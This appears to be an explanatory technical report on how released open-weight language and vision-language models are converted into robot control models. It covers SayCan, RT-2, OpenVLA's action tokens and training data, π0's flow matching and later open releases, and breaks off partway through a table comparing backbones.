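# Vision-language-action robot models built on released open language models

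## How a language model comes to control a robot

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and a written instruction such as "pick up the apple" and outputs movements for a robot. Researchers usually build one from an existing language model. They join it to a component that encodes images, then train it on data that includes recordings of people steering robots until it can output movements as well as words. Some of these language models are open-weight, meaning the developer has published the trained parameters. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it.

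A company builds a model that reads and writes text, tests it as a text model, and publishes it. Other people later adapt it to control a robot arm. In June 2024, researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and several other institutions released a robot model built on Meta's open-weight language model Llama 2, which they presented in *OpenVLA* (2024). Such conversions raise the question of whether a released model can gain physical abilities that its developer's tests never considered, and how far those abilities extend in practice.

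A robot model's backbone is the pretrained model it is built on. Often the backbone is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text. Most recent VLMs have three parts: an encoder that turns an image into lists of numbers, a projector that converts those lists into the form in which a language model receives words, and the language model itself. A policy is the program that maps what a robot senses to what it does next, and a VLA is one kind of policy. A demonstration is a recording of a person steering the robot through a task.

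An embodiment is a particular robot body with its joints, gripper and cameras, and policies do not transfer easily from one body to another. In *RT-1*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained a policy only on recordings of a Kuka industrial arm picking objects out of a bin, then ran it on a different robot facing the same kind of bin. It failed every trial. But adding the Kuka recordings to data from the second robot raised success from 22% to 39%.

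### Robots built one task at a time

*LeRobot* (2026) contrasts learned policies with the traditional approach, in which engineers program a robot as a chain of separate modules that perceive the scene, plan a motion and control the motors. The traditional approach works when the engineers can observe the state of the robot and its surroundings and have a model of how actions change that state. When they lack such a model, the usual alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries actions and the training procedure makes those that earn a reward more likely (*How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned*, 2021).

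Imitation learning starts from demonstrations. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, adjusts the policy's parameters until the action the human operator took becomes the most probable one, given the camera image and the instruction.

Developers typically collected new data for each task or narrow group of tasks, whichever learning method they used, and robot data is expensive. The largest robot manipulation datasets in mid-2024 held between 100,000 and a million examples, according to *OpenVLA*, while language and vision-language models learn from billions of words and images. Starting from a language model is attractive because somebody has already paid for that broader training.

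### The language model as planner

A language model can control a robot in two ways. It can remain a text model and act as a planner, choosing among ready-made skills or writing the control program. Or developers can train it to output the robot's movements directly.

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built a planner called SayCan for a kitchen robot at Google. Their motivating example is a user who says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" A language model on its own might suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no use in a kitchen without one. SayCan therefore restricts the model to a list of skills that the robot already has, each with a short description such as "find a sponge". For every skill the system computes two probabilities. The language model supplies the probability that the description is the right next step for the instruction. A separate network,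 the value function, looks at the camera image and supplies the probability that the skill would succeed from the robot's current position. With *i* for the instruction, *s* for the current state and *ℓ* for the skill's description, the score is:

p(skill advances *i*) ∝ p(skill succeeds | *s*, *ℓ*) × p(*ℓ* | *i*)

The robot performs the skill with the highest product, then the system adds that skill to the text and repeats the calculation until "done" scores highest. For the spill, the robot finds a sponge, picks it up and brings it to the user.

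The team proposed 551 skills and tried 101 instructions. In the mock kitchen where they had trained the skills, human raters judged the plan correct 84% of the time and the execution successful 74% of the time. In a real office kitchen, correct plans fell only to 81%, but successful executions fell to 60%. The gap was wider for 21 requests involving drawers. SayCan planned all of them correctly, but the robot completed only a third. The physical skills therefore limited performance, but the language model also mattered. When the team replaced Google's PaLM with a weaker model, FLAN, and left the robot and its skills unchanged, correct plans fell from 84% to 70% and successful executions from 74% to 61%.

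In *Code as Policies* (2022), Liang, Huang and colleagues had the language model write the robot's program. They gave Codex, an OpenAI model trained to write code, a few examples of commands paired with short Python programs. Codex then wrote programs for new commands that called functions to detect objects and move the robot. For an instruction to move right until an apple comes into view, it wrote a loop that moves the robot right until the object detector finds an apple. This required no further training or robot data.

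In simulation, the generated programs succeeded in 80% of multi-step tasks and 62% of spatial-reasoning tasks when the instructions and objects did not appear in the examples. A policy trained on 30,000 demonstrations scored about zero on both. Liang and colleagues showed successful runs on real robots but did not measure a success rate, so the simulation figures are weak evidence of physical reliability. Their system also checked each program before running it, rejecting import statements and certain commands that execute arbitrary code. These checks protect the computer but do not examine where the arm will go, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell in advance whether a program will be correct.

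A code-writing planner can use only the perception and movement functions that someone has supplied. The survey *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) identifies the main difficulty as the mismatch between code, which is discrete and symbolic, and physical execution, which is continuous, uncertain and dependent on the robot's body and its contact with objects. The approach is still in use, however. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists a series of successors, and leading general-purpose AI models now control robots through software interfaces in much the same way. Writing code is the most direct way for an open-weight text model to control a robot, because the model's parameters don't have to change.

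### RT-2 and movement as text

In *RT-2*, the 2023 paper that gave VLAs their name, Brohan, Brown and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out that the low-level controllers in planner-based systems like SayCan gain nothing from what the language model learned on the web. They therefore asked whether a vision-language model could do the low-level control too. Definitions of the term still vary. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) excludes models that only select from a set of trained skills, whereas *VLA-OS* (2025) counts planners as one type of VLA and also describes hierarchical systems in which a planner sits above a separate policy. OpenVLA and its successors are VLAs in the narrower sense.

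The RT-2 team wrote robot movements as text. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. The team described each robot action with eight whole numbers: one that signals whether the task is finished, three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its rotation, and one for how far the gripper opens. They divided the range of every quantity except the finish signal into 256 equal bins and recorded the bin number. One action in the paper is "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255". The position numbers in the paper are displacements, although Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, describes them as coordinates for the gripper to move to.

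The team built on two closed Google models, PaLI-X and PaLM-E. PaLI-X already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000, so the bins needed no new vocabulary. In PaLM-E the team overwrote the 256 least-used tokens. Neither network gained any new parameters. Each training example paired a camera image and a question (what action should the robot take to do this task?) with the string of numbers as the answer. Because the operator's action is now the next piece of text, ordinary next-token training amounts to behavioural cloning, so the conversion needs little new machinery. The team also kept the original web data in the training mix so that the model would not lose what it had learned before. Robot data made up about half of the mix for PaLI-X and two-thirds for PaLM-E.

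The robot data came from the earlier RT-1 project. Over 17 months, operators had recorded about 130,000 demonstrations on 13 robots in several office-kitchen settings, covering 744 instructions such as "place water bottle upright". The operator stood in sight of the robot and steered it with two virtual-reality remotes, and the system translated the remotes' movements into gripper movements.

RT-2 receives an image and an instruction and returns eight numbers. The robot then makes a small movement, and the camera sends a new image. The largest version had 55 billion parameters, too many for the computers that usually control robots, so it ran in Google's cloud and produced one to three outputs a second.

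Brohan and colleagues ran about 6,000 trials. The table compares two versions of RT-2 with RT-1, a 35-million-parameter policy that learned from the same demonstrations without a vision-language backbone.

| Success rate | RT-1 | RT-2 (PaLI-X, 55 billion parameters) | RT-2 (PaLM-E, 12 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the robot data | 92% | 91% | 93% |
| New objects, backgrounds and rooms | 32% | 62% | 62% |
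| Instructions needing concepts absent from the robot data | 17% | 60% | 40% |
| Moving a can to a named celebrity's photograph | 20% | 53% | 33% |

The backbone made no difference on familiar tasks but roughly doubled success in unfamiliar conditions. In a comparison that isolates its contribution, a 5-billion-parameter network trained from scratch succeeded in 9% of the unfamiliar cases, while the same network succeeded in 42% when it started from its pretrained weights and was then trained only on robot data. One caveat is that PaLM-E's original training data included robot images that may resemble the test scenes, though without the low-level actions.

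The celebrity test became the best-known result. Researchers put a can of Coca-Cola near photographs of Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Snoop Dogg and told the robot to move the can to one of them. Lee reports that Karol Hausman, then a member of the team, later said this was when the idea clicked for them, because no robot recording had contained Taylor Swift. The test is weak evidence, however. It had three instructions with five runs each, so 53% is 8 successes out of 15, and a robot that always moved the can to one of the three photographs at random would succeed a third of the time, as the PaLM-E version did. The wider set of new-concept instructions in the table is stronger evidence. It has 38 instructions with five runs each, including moving an object to a written number or to a cup named in Spanish.

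Web training improved the robot's understanding of instructions and scenes, but Brohan and colleagues report that it gave the robot no new motions. The robot did poorly at grasping objects by a handle, wiping with a towel, using tools and folding. In tests on another robot that pushes objects around a table, the model moved to the correct object, a pen, but the pen rolled off the table. A VLA's physical abilities come mainly from its demonstrations, and the backbone widens the range of objects and instructions to which those abilities apply. People can read SayCan's plan and Codex's program, but the internal decisions of an end-to-end model such as a VLA are harder to inspect than those of a modular system, as *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes.

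RT-2 remained closed, but its paper said that others would need a good vision-language model they could fine-tune to repeat the work. The paper expressed hope for more open models and for companies to let customers fine-tune closed ones, and described fine-tuning access alone as sufficient to build a VLA.

### Assessing a model before release

A release assessment is the set of tests that a developer runs and reports before publishing a model. The model card for RT-1, for example, lists the intended use as controlling one make of robot, describes the model as "not suitable for interaction with humans", and notes that nobody had yet evaluated it for use outside its research setting. The RT-1 team knew they were building a robot controller, whereas the developer of a text model may write its assessment before anyone has connected the model to a robot.

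Several kinds of evidence help show whether that gap matters. Design papers show that a conversion works and how much data and computing it needs, but the people who built the model usually also ran the tests. Laboratory and simulated benchmarks allow models to be compared, but mostly on tasks close to their training data. Blind trials, in which the people running or scoring the robot do not know which model is controlling it, are a better guide to performance in an unfamiliar room. Download counts and hardware prices indicate how many people could build such a system, but are much weaker evidence of what they do with it. Licences and liability law determine what a builder may do and who is liable for harm. The argument that open robot models could give physical power to a hostile AI relies on all of this evidence and on assumptions about future systems that no present trial can test.

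## How OpenVLA was made from Llama 2

OpenVLA followed RT-2's method but used parts anyone could download. It began as Prismatic, an open vision-language model built on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and was trained further on recordings of robots. The resulting model and its training code were released under the permissive MIT licence, although the Llama 2 parameters in the model came with Meta's terms.

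### Adding vision to Llama 2

Llama 2 turns each token into a long list of numbers, its embedding, and predicts the next token from the embeddings so far. In a vision-language model, the encoder and projector turn a picture into embeddings of the same length. In *Prismatic VLMs*, Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues (2024) trained a family of vision-language models to find out which design choices matter, and OpenVLA's backbone belongs to that family.

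The software first scales the camera image to 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into 256 square patches. Two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, with about 600 million parameters in total, then process every patch. DINOv2 learned from images alone, and Karamcheti and colleagues believe it captures low-level spatial properties. SigLIP learned from images paired with text, so its output reflects more of what the objects are. For each patch, the model joins the two encoders' lists of numbers end to end into one longer list, so the number of patches stays at 256. This saves a lot of computation, because the computation needed for attention, the operation by which a language model relates the parts of its input, grows with the square of the input's length.

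The projector is a very small network that turns each joined list into an embedding. It has two layers according to *OpenVLA* and three according to a follow-up paper, *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). Llama 2 processes the 256 image embeddings and the embeddings of the instruction as one sequence.

Karamcheti and colleagues trained the projector and Llama 2 on roughly a million examples to predict text about images, and left the parameters of the two encoders unchanged. Training a 7-billion-parameter model took under nine hours on eight A100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre processor. Combining DINOv2 with SigLIP improved scores by 5 to 10% on tests of locating objects and on a set of harder questions about images.

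They also compared the base version of Llama 2, which has learned only to continue text, with Vicuna, a version other developers had tuned for conversation. Vicuna gave no significant improvement and more often described things that were not in the picture, so they chose the base model. A base model lacks the safety training that developers give to chat models. Prismatic's only safety training came from 40,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT, many of which showed ChatGPT declining an offensive request. When Karamcheti and colleagues left these conversations out, the model built on Llama 2 gave racist answers. The safeguards in OpenVLA's backbone therefore came from these conversations rather than from Meta, and they concerned offensive language.

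### Writing movements in Llama 2's vocabulary

OpenVLA outputs seven numbers for each movement, which are RT-2's eight minus the signal that the task is finished. Like RT-2, it divides the range of each number into 256 equal bins. RT-2's range ran from the smallest to the largest value in the data, while OpenVLA's runs from the 1st to the 99th percentile, which leaves out the most extreme values.

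Suppose this range is -20 mm to +20 mm for one robot's sideways movement. Dividing 40 mm by 256 gives bins 0.15625 mm wide. A movement of 5.1 mm is 25.1 mm above the bottom of the range, and 25.1 divided by 0.15625 is about 160.6, so it falls in bin 160, counting from 0. That bin covers 5.00 to 5.16 mm. When the model outputs bin 160, the software sends the robot the middle value, 5.08 mm, which is off by 0.02 mm.

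The team used percentiles to keep outliers from widening the bins. If the same data contained a few faulty recordings with jumps of 200 mm in both directions, bins that ran to the extremes would each be 1.56 mm wide, and movements of 5.1 mm and 6 mm would get the same token.

Every bin also needs a token. Llama 2's tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens, reserves only 100 spare entries, too few for 256 bins. The team therefore overwrote the 256 least-used entries, which are the last 256 in the vocabulary of 32,000. In PyTorch's *VocabTailActionTokenizer*, a published reimplementation of this scheme, these are tokens 31,744 to 31,999. The code treats the 256 values as the edges of bins, a detail the paper's description leaves out, so there are really 255 bins, each 0.157 mm wide in the example. The movement of 5.1 mm still falls in bin 160 and becomes token 31,839, and the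 robot receives 5.18 mm.

The distance a token represents depends on the robot. According to the OpenVLA model card, users must convert the outputs with statistics computed separately for each robot and dataset, and in the sample code the user names the dataset whose scale applies. The same seven tokens can therefore move one arm by 5 mm and another by several times as much.

Training is behavioural cloning, as it was for RT-2. If *t*₁ to *t*₇ are the tokens for the operator's recorded movement, the loss that training reduces is:

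L = −Σⱼ log p(*t*ⱼ | image, instruction, *t*₁, …, *t*ⱼ₋₁), for *j* = 1 to 7

The training loss counts only the seven action tokens, not the words of the instruction, which the model receives as input. A correct token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 0.05 if the model gave it 0.95. The loss treats the bins as unrelated symbols, so the model has to learn from the data which bins are close together. If the correct bin is 160, confidently predicting bin 161 adds as much to the loss as confidently predicting bin 20, although bin 161 is a fraction of a millimetre away and bin 20 would move the arm about 17 mm in the opposite direction.

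### The robot data

The recordings came from Open X-Embodiment (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023), a shared collection that pooled 60 existing robot datasets from 34 laboratories. It held more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot, including single arms, two-armed machines and four-legged ones. The collection represented every action as seven numbers but aligned the data only coarsely. The numbers could stand for positions or velocities and did not share a coordinate frame, so the same seven numbers could produce very different motions on two robots.

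O'Neill and colleagues tested whether data from one robot helps another. They retrained RT-1 and RT-2 on recordings from nine types of arm and ran 3,600 trials. On four of five small datasets, the retrained RT-1 beat the policy of the laboratory that had collected the data. The table gives results for versions of RT-2 on the Google robot in two tests. One test used skills that only a different robot had demonstrated, and the other used unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms.

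| Version of RT-2 | Skills from another robot's data | Unfamiliar objects and rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 55 billion parameters, Google robot data only | 27.3% | 62% |
| 55 billion, pooled data | 75.8% | 61% |
| 55 billion, pooled data without BridgeData V2 | 42.8% | 54% |
| 5 billion, pooled data, several recent images | 44.4% | 52% |
| 5 billion, pooled data, current image only | 14.5% | 30% |
| 5 billion, several images, no web data mixed in | 48.7% | 47% |
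| 5 billion, several images, no web data, untrained at the start | 0% | 1% |

Pooling nearly tripled success on the borrowed skills but made no difference with unfamiliar objects. Much of the gain came from BridgeData V2, a set of recordings made on a small robot arm called the WidowX. Without those recordings, success on the borrowed skills fell by 33 percentage points.

The collection had grown to more than 70 datasets and two million recordings by the time the OpenVLA team used it. They kept only single-arm recordings with at least one camera view from outside the robot. They then applied a weighting scheme from Octo, an earlier open robot policy, which favors datasets with varied tasks and scenes and reduces or drops repetitive ones. This left 970,000 recordings. BridgeData V2, the RT-1 recordings and the Kuka bin-picking recordings made up 39% of the mix.

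Every BridgeData V2 demonstration began with a recorded movement of zero, so models trained on the raw data often predicted zero and froze in the middle of a task. Removing the first step of each demonstration mostly fixed the problem.

The team had less success with DROID, a large and varied dataset that made up 10% of the training mix. The model's accuracy on DROID's action tokens stayed low throughout, so they removed the dataset for the last third of training. They suggested that DROID might need a larger share of the mix or a larger model. *FAST* (2025) points to another possible cause, the way OpenVLA turned movements into tokens. Its method compresses a sequence of movements before turning it into tokens, and it reports the first efficient training of a VLA on DROID. Its advantage over OpenVLA-style bins was largest on data with many movements per second. The two teams' models also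 differed in other ways, so the evidence that the bins were at fault is only suggestive.

### Training and speed

Language models usually pass through their training data once or twice, but OpenVLA made 27 passes because its performance on real robots kept improving until it predicted more than 95% of the training tokens correctly. The final run took 14 days on 64 A100s, or about 21,500 GPU-hours. That is roughly 300 times the computing that Karamcheti and colleagues needed to turn Llama 2 into a vision-language model. People who adapt the released model to a new task don't have to repeat this run and need far less computing.

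The finished model needs 15 GB of memory and produces about six actions a second on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. It is faster than the largest RT-2 and does not need Google's cloud. The OpenVLA team also released software that runs the model on a separate computer and streams the actions to the robot, so the robot does not need a powerful processor.

### The design experiments

The team tested their main choices on BridgeData V2 alone, because training on the full mixture for every experiment would have cost too much.

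The OpenVLA team compared three open vision-language models as backbones: IDEFICS-1, LLaVA and Prismatic. IDEFICS-1 and LLaVA did about equally well with one object in front of the robot. When the robot had to pick the object named in the instruction from several, LLaVA's success rate was 35 percentage points higher. Prismatic beat LLaVA by about 10 points on both kinds of task. The team credited Prismatic's two encoders, but a later experiment supports this only weakly. Removing one of them, DINOv2, from a model trained on BridgeData V2 lowered success from 45.6% to 40.6% over 80 trials each, and the standard error of each figure was more than five points. The three backbones also differ in more than their encoders, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

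Models given images of 384 by 384 pixels did no better than models given images of 224 by 224, and took three times as long to train. By contrast, Karamcheti and colleagues had found that higher resolution helps models answer questions about images.

The OpenVLA team found that robot control improved when the image encoders were trained along with the rest of the model. In 60 trials of each approach, models with trained encoders succeeded 80.0% of the time and models with frozen encoders 46.7%. These figures leave out several tests that the team abandoned because the models with frozen encoders moved erratically and almost never succeeded. Karamcheti and colleagues had found the opposite for Prismatic, which became much worse when its encoders were trained, especially at locating objects. The OpenVLA team's explanation is that the original encoders may not capture enough fine spatial detail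 for precise movement.

### How much the borrowed model contributes

The last two rows of the table are the strongest evidence that the pretrained model matters. With identical robot data, a 5-billion-parameter network that began with web-trained parameters succeeded in nearly half of the trials, while the same network without them almost never succeeded. The RT-2 team had reported a similar gap. But both comparisons used Google's closed models and removed the visual and linguistic training together, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from the language model. A network of that size may also be a poor choice for learning from robot data alone, since the far smaller RT-1 did well on familiar tasks without a vision-language backbone.

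The OpenVLA team did not train a version without Llama 2's parameters. Even the model they label "scratch" in their later tests is Prismatic, trained directly on the new task without the Open X-Embodiment stage. They did measure the contribution of the robot data. A model with the same backbone, trained only on BridgeData V2, succeeded in 45.6% of trials on eight tasks, against 76.3% for the full OpenVLA. But on the one task that tested whether the robot chose the object named in the instruction, the model trained on the smaller dataset scored 8 out of 10 and the full OpenVLA scored 7.5, with half marks for partial success. This is consistent with the RT-2 result that the backbone supplies the understanding of instructions and the demonstrations supply the physical skill, although ten trials of one task are weak evidence.

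There is also little sign that Llama 2 in particular was important. When Karamcheti and colleagues replaced it with Mistral, a newer language model that scored higher on text benchmarks, the resulting vision-language models were not significantly better, though they did not test the Mistral versions on robots. According to *OpenAI-Platform* (2026), the backbones of recent robot models range from 500 million parameters to Prismatic's 7 billion, and most have between 2 and 4 billion. Llama 2 was probably convenient but replaceable. If so, Meta could not have prevented a model like OpenVLA by withholding it. The 30-point gain from more varied robot data suggests that the shared recordings were harder to replace.

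### Limits that the team reported

OpenVLA receives one image at a time, with no record of earlier images and no readings from the robot's joints. The table suggests that the lack of earlier images hurts performance, since giving the 5-billion-parameter RT-2 several recent images tripled its success on borrowed skills and raised its success with unfamiliar objects from 30% to 52%.

It is also too slow for some robots. The team's example is ALOHA, a two-armed system that needs 50 movements a second. At seven tokens per movement for a single arm, that requires at least 350 tokens a second, and OpenVLA generates about 42. *NAC*, a later paper on action tokenizers, describes the sequences this kind of binning produces as prohibitively long for high-frequency control. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* replaces Llama 2's output layer with a small network that produces continuous movements.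 But *ActionCodec* (2026) cites several studies as evidence that a model that outputs movements as tokens keeps more of its general knowledge and follows instructions better, and looks for a better way to make the tokens.

OpenVLA outperformed the much larger RT-2-X overall in the OpenVLA team's own tests, but the team acknowledged that success rates were typically below 90%. They left open how the size of the backbone affects performance. They trained on robot data alone and also left open whether mixing in web data, as the RT-2 team had done, would help. O'Neill and colleagues found little difference between the two approaches. RT-2-X did better than OpenVLA on tasks involving concepts from the web, which the OpenVLA team attributed partly to RT-2-X's continued training on web data.

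According to the model card, the downloaded OpenVLA model does not work on a robot or in a setup absent from its training data unless the user collects new demonstrations and fine-tunes it. The developers imposed few restrictions on its use. The *OpenVLA* entry in MIT's AI Agent Index lists no safety evaluations, outside testing, guardrails or conditions on who may use the model.

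## Later open robot models and the backbones they use

OpenVLA produces action tokens too slowly for a robot that needs 50 movements a second. Later teams kept the pretrained vision-language model but changed the part that produces movements. They also trained on far more robot data and took their backbones from a few companies.

### The action expert and flow matching

The robotics company Physical Intelligence introduced the most widely copied design in October 2024. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) builds on PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter open-weight model from Google, and adds an action expert, a smaller network of 300 million parameters that produces movements as continuous numbers. The backbone processes two or three camera images and the instruction. The action expert processes the robot's joint angles and the movements, and it can use what the backbone has computed about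 the scene.

π0 produces a chunk of 50 future movements at once, which is one second of motion for a robot that makes 50 movements a second. A two-armed robot in the π0 data needs 14 numbers per movement, so a chunk holds 700 numbers. OpenVLA's method would need 700 tokens in sequence to describe the same second.

The action expert generates the whole chunk together by flow matching, a variant of the diffusion technique used in image generators. During training, the software takes a recorded chunk *A*, a chunk of random noise *ε* of the same size, and a number *τ* between 0 and 1. It mixes the recording and the noise:

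A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

At *τ* = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at *τ* = 1 it is the recorded movement. In between, it lies on a straight line from one to the other. A point that travels along this line as *τ* rises has the constant velocity *A* − *ε*. The network *v* receives the mixture, the value of *τ* and the observation *o* (the images, instruction and joint angles), and learns to predict that velocity. The loss is:

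L = ‖v(A^τ, o, τ) − (A − ε)‖²

Black and colleagues print the target with the opposite sign, which contradicts their own rule for generating movements. Other papers, including the *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026), use the sign shown here.

To move the robot, the software draws new noise and takes ten steps from *τ* = 0 to *τ* = 1, adding a tenth of the predicted velocity to the chunk at each step. Suppose one number in a recorded chunk is a sideways movement of 5.1 mm and the noise for that number is −2.9 mm. The velocity is 8.0 mm, and the halfway mixture is 1.1 mm. If the network predicts the velocity perfectly, each step adds 0.8 mm and the number reaches 5.1 mm. The backbone processes the images and instruction once per chunk, and only the small action expert runs ten times.

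Many different recordings could have produced the same mixture, so the network learns the average velocity over all of them. Different starting noise can therefore lead to different movements, which helps when demonstrators disagree. If half steer left around a cup and half steer right, a network trained to predict one movement directly would learn the average and hit the cup. Flow matching can produce either route, and action tokens can also represent both.

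The randomness also makes the models harder to test. *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that π0's success rate in simulation could vary by as much as 20 percentage points in either direction between repeated runs from the same starting state.

Most of π0's robot data was private. Physical Intelligence recorded more than 10,000 hours of demonstrations on seven robot configurations, and public datasets made up only 9.1% of the training mixture. Other people therefore cannot repeat the training, even with the released parameters. In *MolmoAct2*, Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026) criticize the few leading robot models with published weights, including π0, for being released without the data and training procedures needed to reproduce them.

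### Training with tokens and flow matching together

Flow matching produces precise movements but has little effect on the backbone. X Square Robot, the Chinese company behind Wall-OSS-0.5, measured how much each part of training changed the backbone's parameters. After the early stages, flow matching accounted for only about 5% of the change. Predicting tokens has a much stronger effect because the backbone was originally trained that way, but the movements recovered from tokens are too coarse for precise control.

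Wall-OSS-0.5 therefore uses both. During training, the backbone predicts action tokens and answers questions about images, while the action expert learns by flow matching. The total loss is:

L = L_flow + 0.01 L_tokens + 0.01 L_text

The small weights bring the two token losses down to the scale of the flow-matching loss. When the robot is operating, the model does not use the tokens, and only the action expert generates movement. Unlike OpenVLA's bins, the tokens come from a separate network that learned to compress a second of movement into a few tokens and match them to the camera images.

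Developers disagree about how much the action expert's errors should change the backbone. π0.5, the successor to π0, stops them from changing it at all, according to the Wall-OSS-0.5 report. X Square Robot's earlier model, described in *Igniting VLMs toward the Embodied Space* (2025), first learned to predict tokens, then trained its flow-matching part with the backbone frozen, and finally trained everything together. Wall-OSS-0.5 combines all the losses from the start, and its developers report that blocking the errors or delaying the joint training made the robot perform substantially worse.

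In *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), Xiaomi trained the backbone to predict several candidate action chunks directly, correcting only the one closest to the recording. The action expert performed worse when it had access to these predictions. The team suspected that it was copying them instead of using the images and instruction, so they hid the predictions from it.

*A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, by Lin, Arora and colleagues, provides evidence against action tokens. They trained 89 policies from Google's PaliGemma 2 at the Toyota Research Institute and tested them in 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real trials. Adding action tokens to flow matching gave no statistically significant benefit, but adding ordinary image-and-text data helped with unfamiliar tasks and following instructions. The study tested two existing kinds of token and not X Square Robot's, so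 the results don't strictly conflict. But it is larger and more carefully controlled than X Square Robot's comparison, and X Square Robot was testing its own method.

### The main open releases

The table lists the best-known open robot models from 2024 to late 2026. Dates are those of the paper or announcement.

| Model | Developer and date | Backbone (maker) | Parameters | Published, and licence |
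|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Stanford, Berkeley and others, June 2024 | Prismatic, on Llama 2 (Meta) | 7 billion | Weights and training code; MIT, plus Meta's terms for Llama 2 |
| π0 and π0.5 | Physical Intelligence, October 2024 and April 2025 | PaliGemma (Google) | 3.3 billion (π0) | Weights; Apache 2.0 listed for π0.5 |
| GR00T N1 to N1.7 | NVIDIA, from March 2025 | Cosmos Reason (NVIDIA) in N1.6 | 3 billion (N1.7) | Weights; NVIDIA licence covering commercial use from N1.7 |
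| SmolVLA | Hugging Face, June 2025 | SmolVLM2 (Hugging Face) | 450 million | Weights, code and data |
| LingBot-VLA | Robbyant (Ant Group), January 2026 | Qwen2.5-VL (Alibaba) | 3 billion (backbone) | Weights and code |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and -1 | Xiaomi, February and July 2026 | Qwen3-VL (Alibaba) in version 1 | 2.6 to 10.5 billion (version 1) | Weights, with code for later training and deployment (version 1) |
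| MolmoAct2 | Allen Institute for AI, May 2026 | Molmo2-ER (Allen Institute for AI) | 4 billion (backbone) | Weights, code and data |
| Wall-OSS-0.5 | X Square Robot, May 2026 | Qwen2.5-VL (Alibaba) | Over 4 billion | Weights, training code and recipes |
| Isaac 0.5 | Perceptron, 2026 | One network trained on video, text and robot data together | 36 billion | Weights; Apache 2.0 |
| Praxis-1 | Runway, November 2026 | Runway's own video model | 27 billion | Weights, with code for running and fine-tuning; Apache 2.0 |

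Developers mean different things by "open". The Allen Institute for AI released everything needed to repeat its training, including 720 hours of new recordings from a two-armed robot. Xiaomi's release in August 2026 covered the steps from training on real robots to deployment, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), but the model's abilities depend on an earlier stage that used over 100,000 hours of recordings. X Square Robot (2026) published its training code and optimizer along with the weights.

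Some licences changed between versions. NVIDIA says in its *EARLY ACCESS* announcement for GR00T N1.7 that commercial licensing "is now included", which it says removes a barrier for developers who had been using the earlier models in research. The Apache 2.0 entry for π0.5 comes from a third-party catalogue, LLM Reference's *pi 0.5*, so it is less certain than the entries for Perceptron's *Isaac-0.5* and Praxis-1, which come from the developers' own pages.

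### One company's model in another company's robot

The *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026) finds that recent models rely mainly on two families of backbone, Google's PaliGemma and Alibaba's Qwen-VL. In the table, a Chinese phone maker, a robotics start-up and an affiliate of a payments company all use Alibaba's models. Black and colleagues chose PaliGemma for convenience and because its small size suits real-time control. They noted that their method would work with any vision-language model.

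General-purpose models also help to prepare the data. Xiaomi collected its 100,000 hours of recordings without robots, by filming people as they picked things up with handheld grippers. The recordings had no written descriptions, so Xiaomi cut them into equal segments and had Qwen3.5-27B, another Alibaba model, describe how the gripper and objects changed in each one. This took about two weeks. Xiaomi's robot model therefore depends on Alibaba for both its backbone and the text used to train it to connect words with movements.

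The makers of these backbones knew, at least in general terms, that people were using them in robots. Google researchers had shown with RT-2 in 2023, a year before PaliGemma appeared, that a vision-language model could become a robot controller. That doesn't show whether the PaliGemma team considered this use.

The evidence about Alibaba is more direct. Five of *VLM4VLA*'s ten authors work on its Qwen team, including Shuai Bai, the first author of the technical reports on Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. The January 2026 paper converts six Qwen models into robot policies. Alibaba has also developed its own robot model, Qwen-VLA, which *LA4VLA* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists alongside OpenVLA and π0. By 2026 at the latest, Alibaba had measured how well its published models control simulated robots. Those experiments tested usefulness and did not assess what someone could do with the resulting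 robot.

NVIDIA, Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI make both the backbone and the robot model. NVIDIA announced that GR00T N1.6 would use Cosmos Reason, its own open vision-language model. The Allen Institute trained its backbone on 3.3 million examples about distances, positions and pointing before adding any movement data. This raised the backbone's average score on 13 tests of reasoning about physical scenes by 17 percentage points, to 63.8%.

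### How much the backbone matters

Llama 2 was probably replaceable in OpenVLA. Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether later backbones are replaceable too. They put nine backbones into the same simple policy, adding less than 1% new parameters, and trained each on the same robot data. Every policy received one camera image and no joint readings.

All the tests were in simulation. In Calvin, the robot attempts five tasks in a row, and the score is the average number it completes before failing. In SimplerEnv, a policy trained on recordings of a real WidowX arm attempts four tasks, and the score is the success rate. The table shows the results when the team discarded the backbone's pretraining and when it kept the pretraining but froze the image encoder.

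| Backbone | Calvin: pretrained | Calvin: untrained at the start | Calvin: frozen image encoder | SimplerEnv: pretrained | SimplerEnv: untrained at the start | SimplerEnv: frozen image encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 3.86 | 1.38 | 2.86 | 48.0% | 15.8% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 4.06 | 1.77 | 2.82 | 46.8% | 18.2% | 25.5% |
| PaliGemma, 3 billion | 3.51 | 1.13 | 0.50 | 55.3% | 14.5% | 13.3% |

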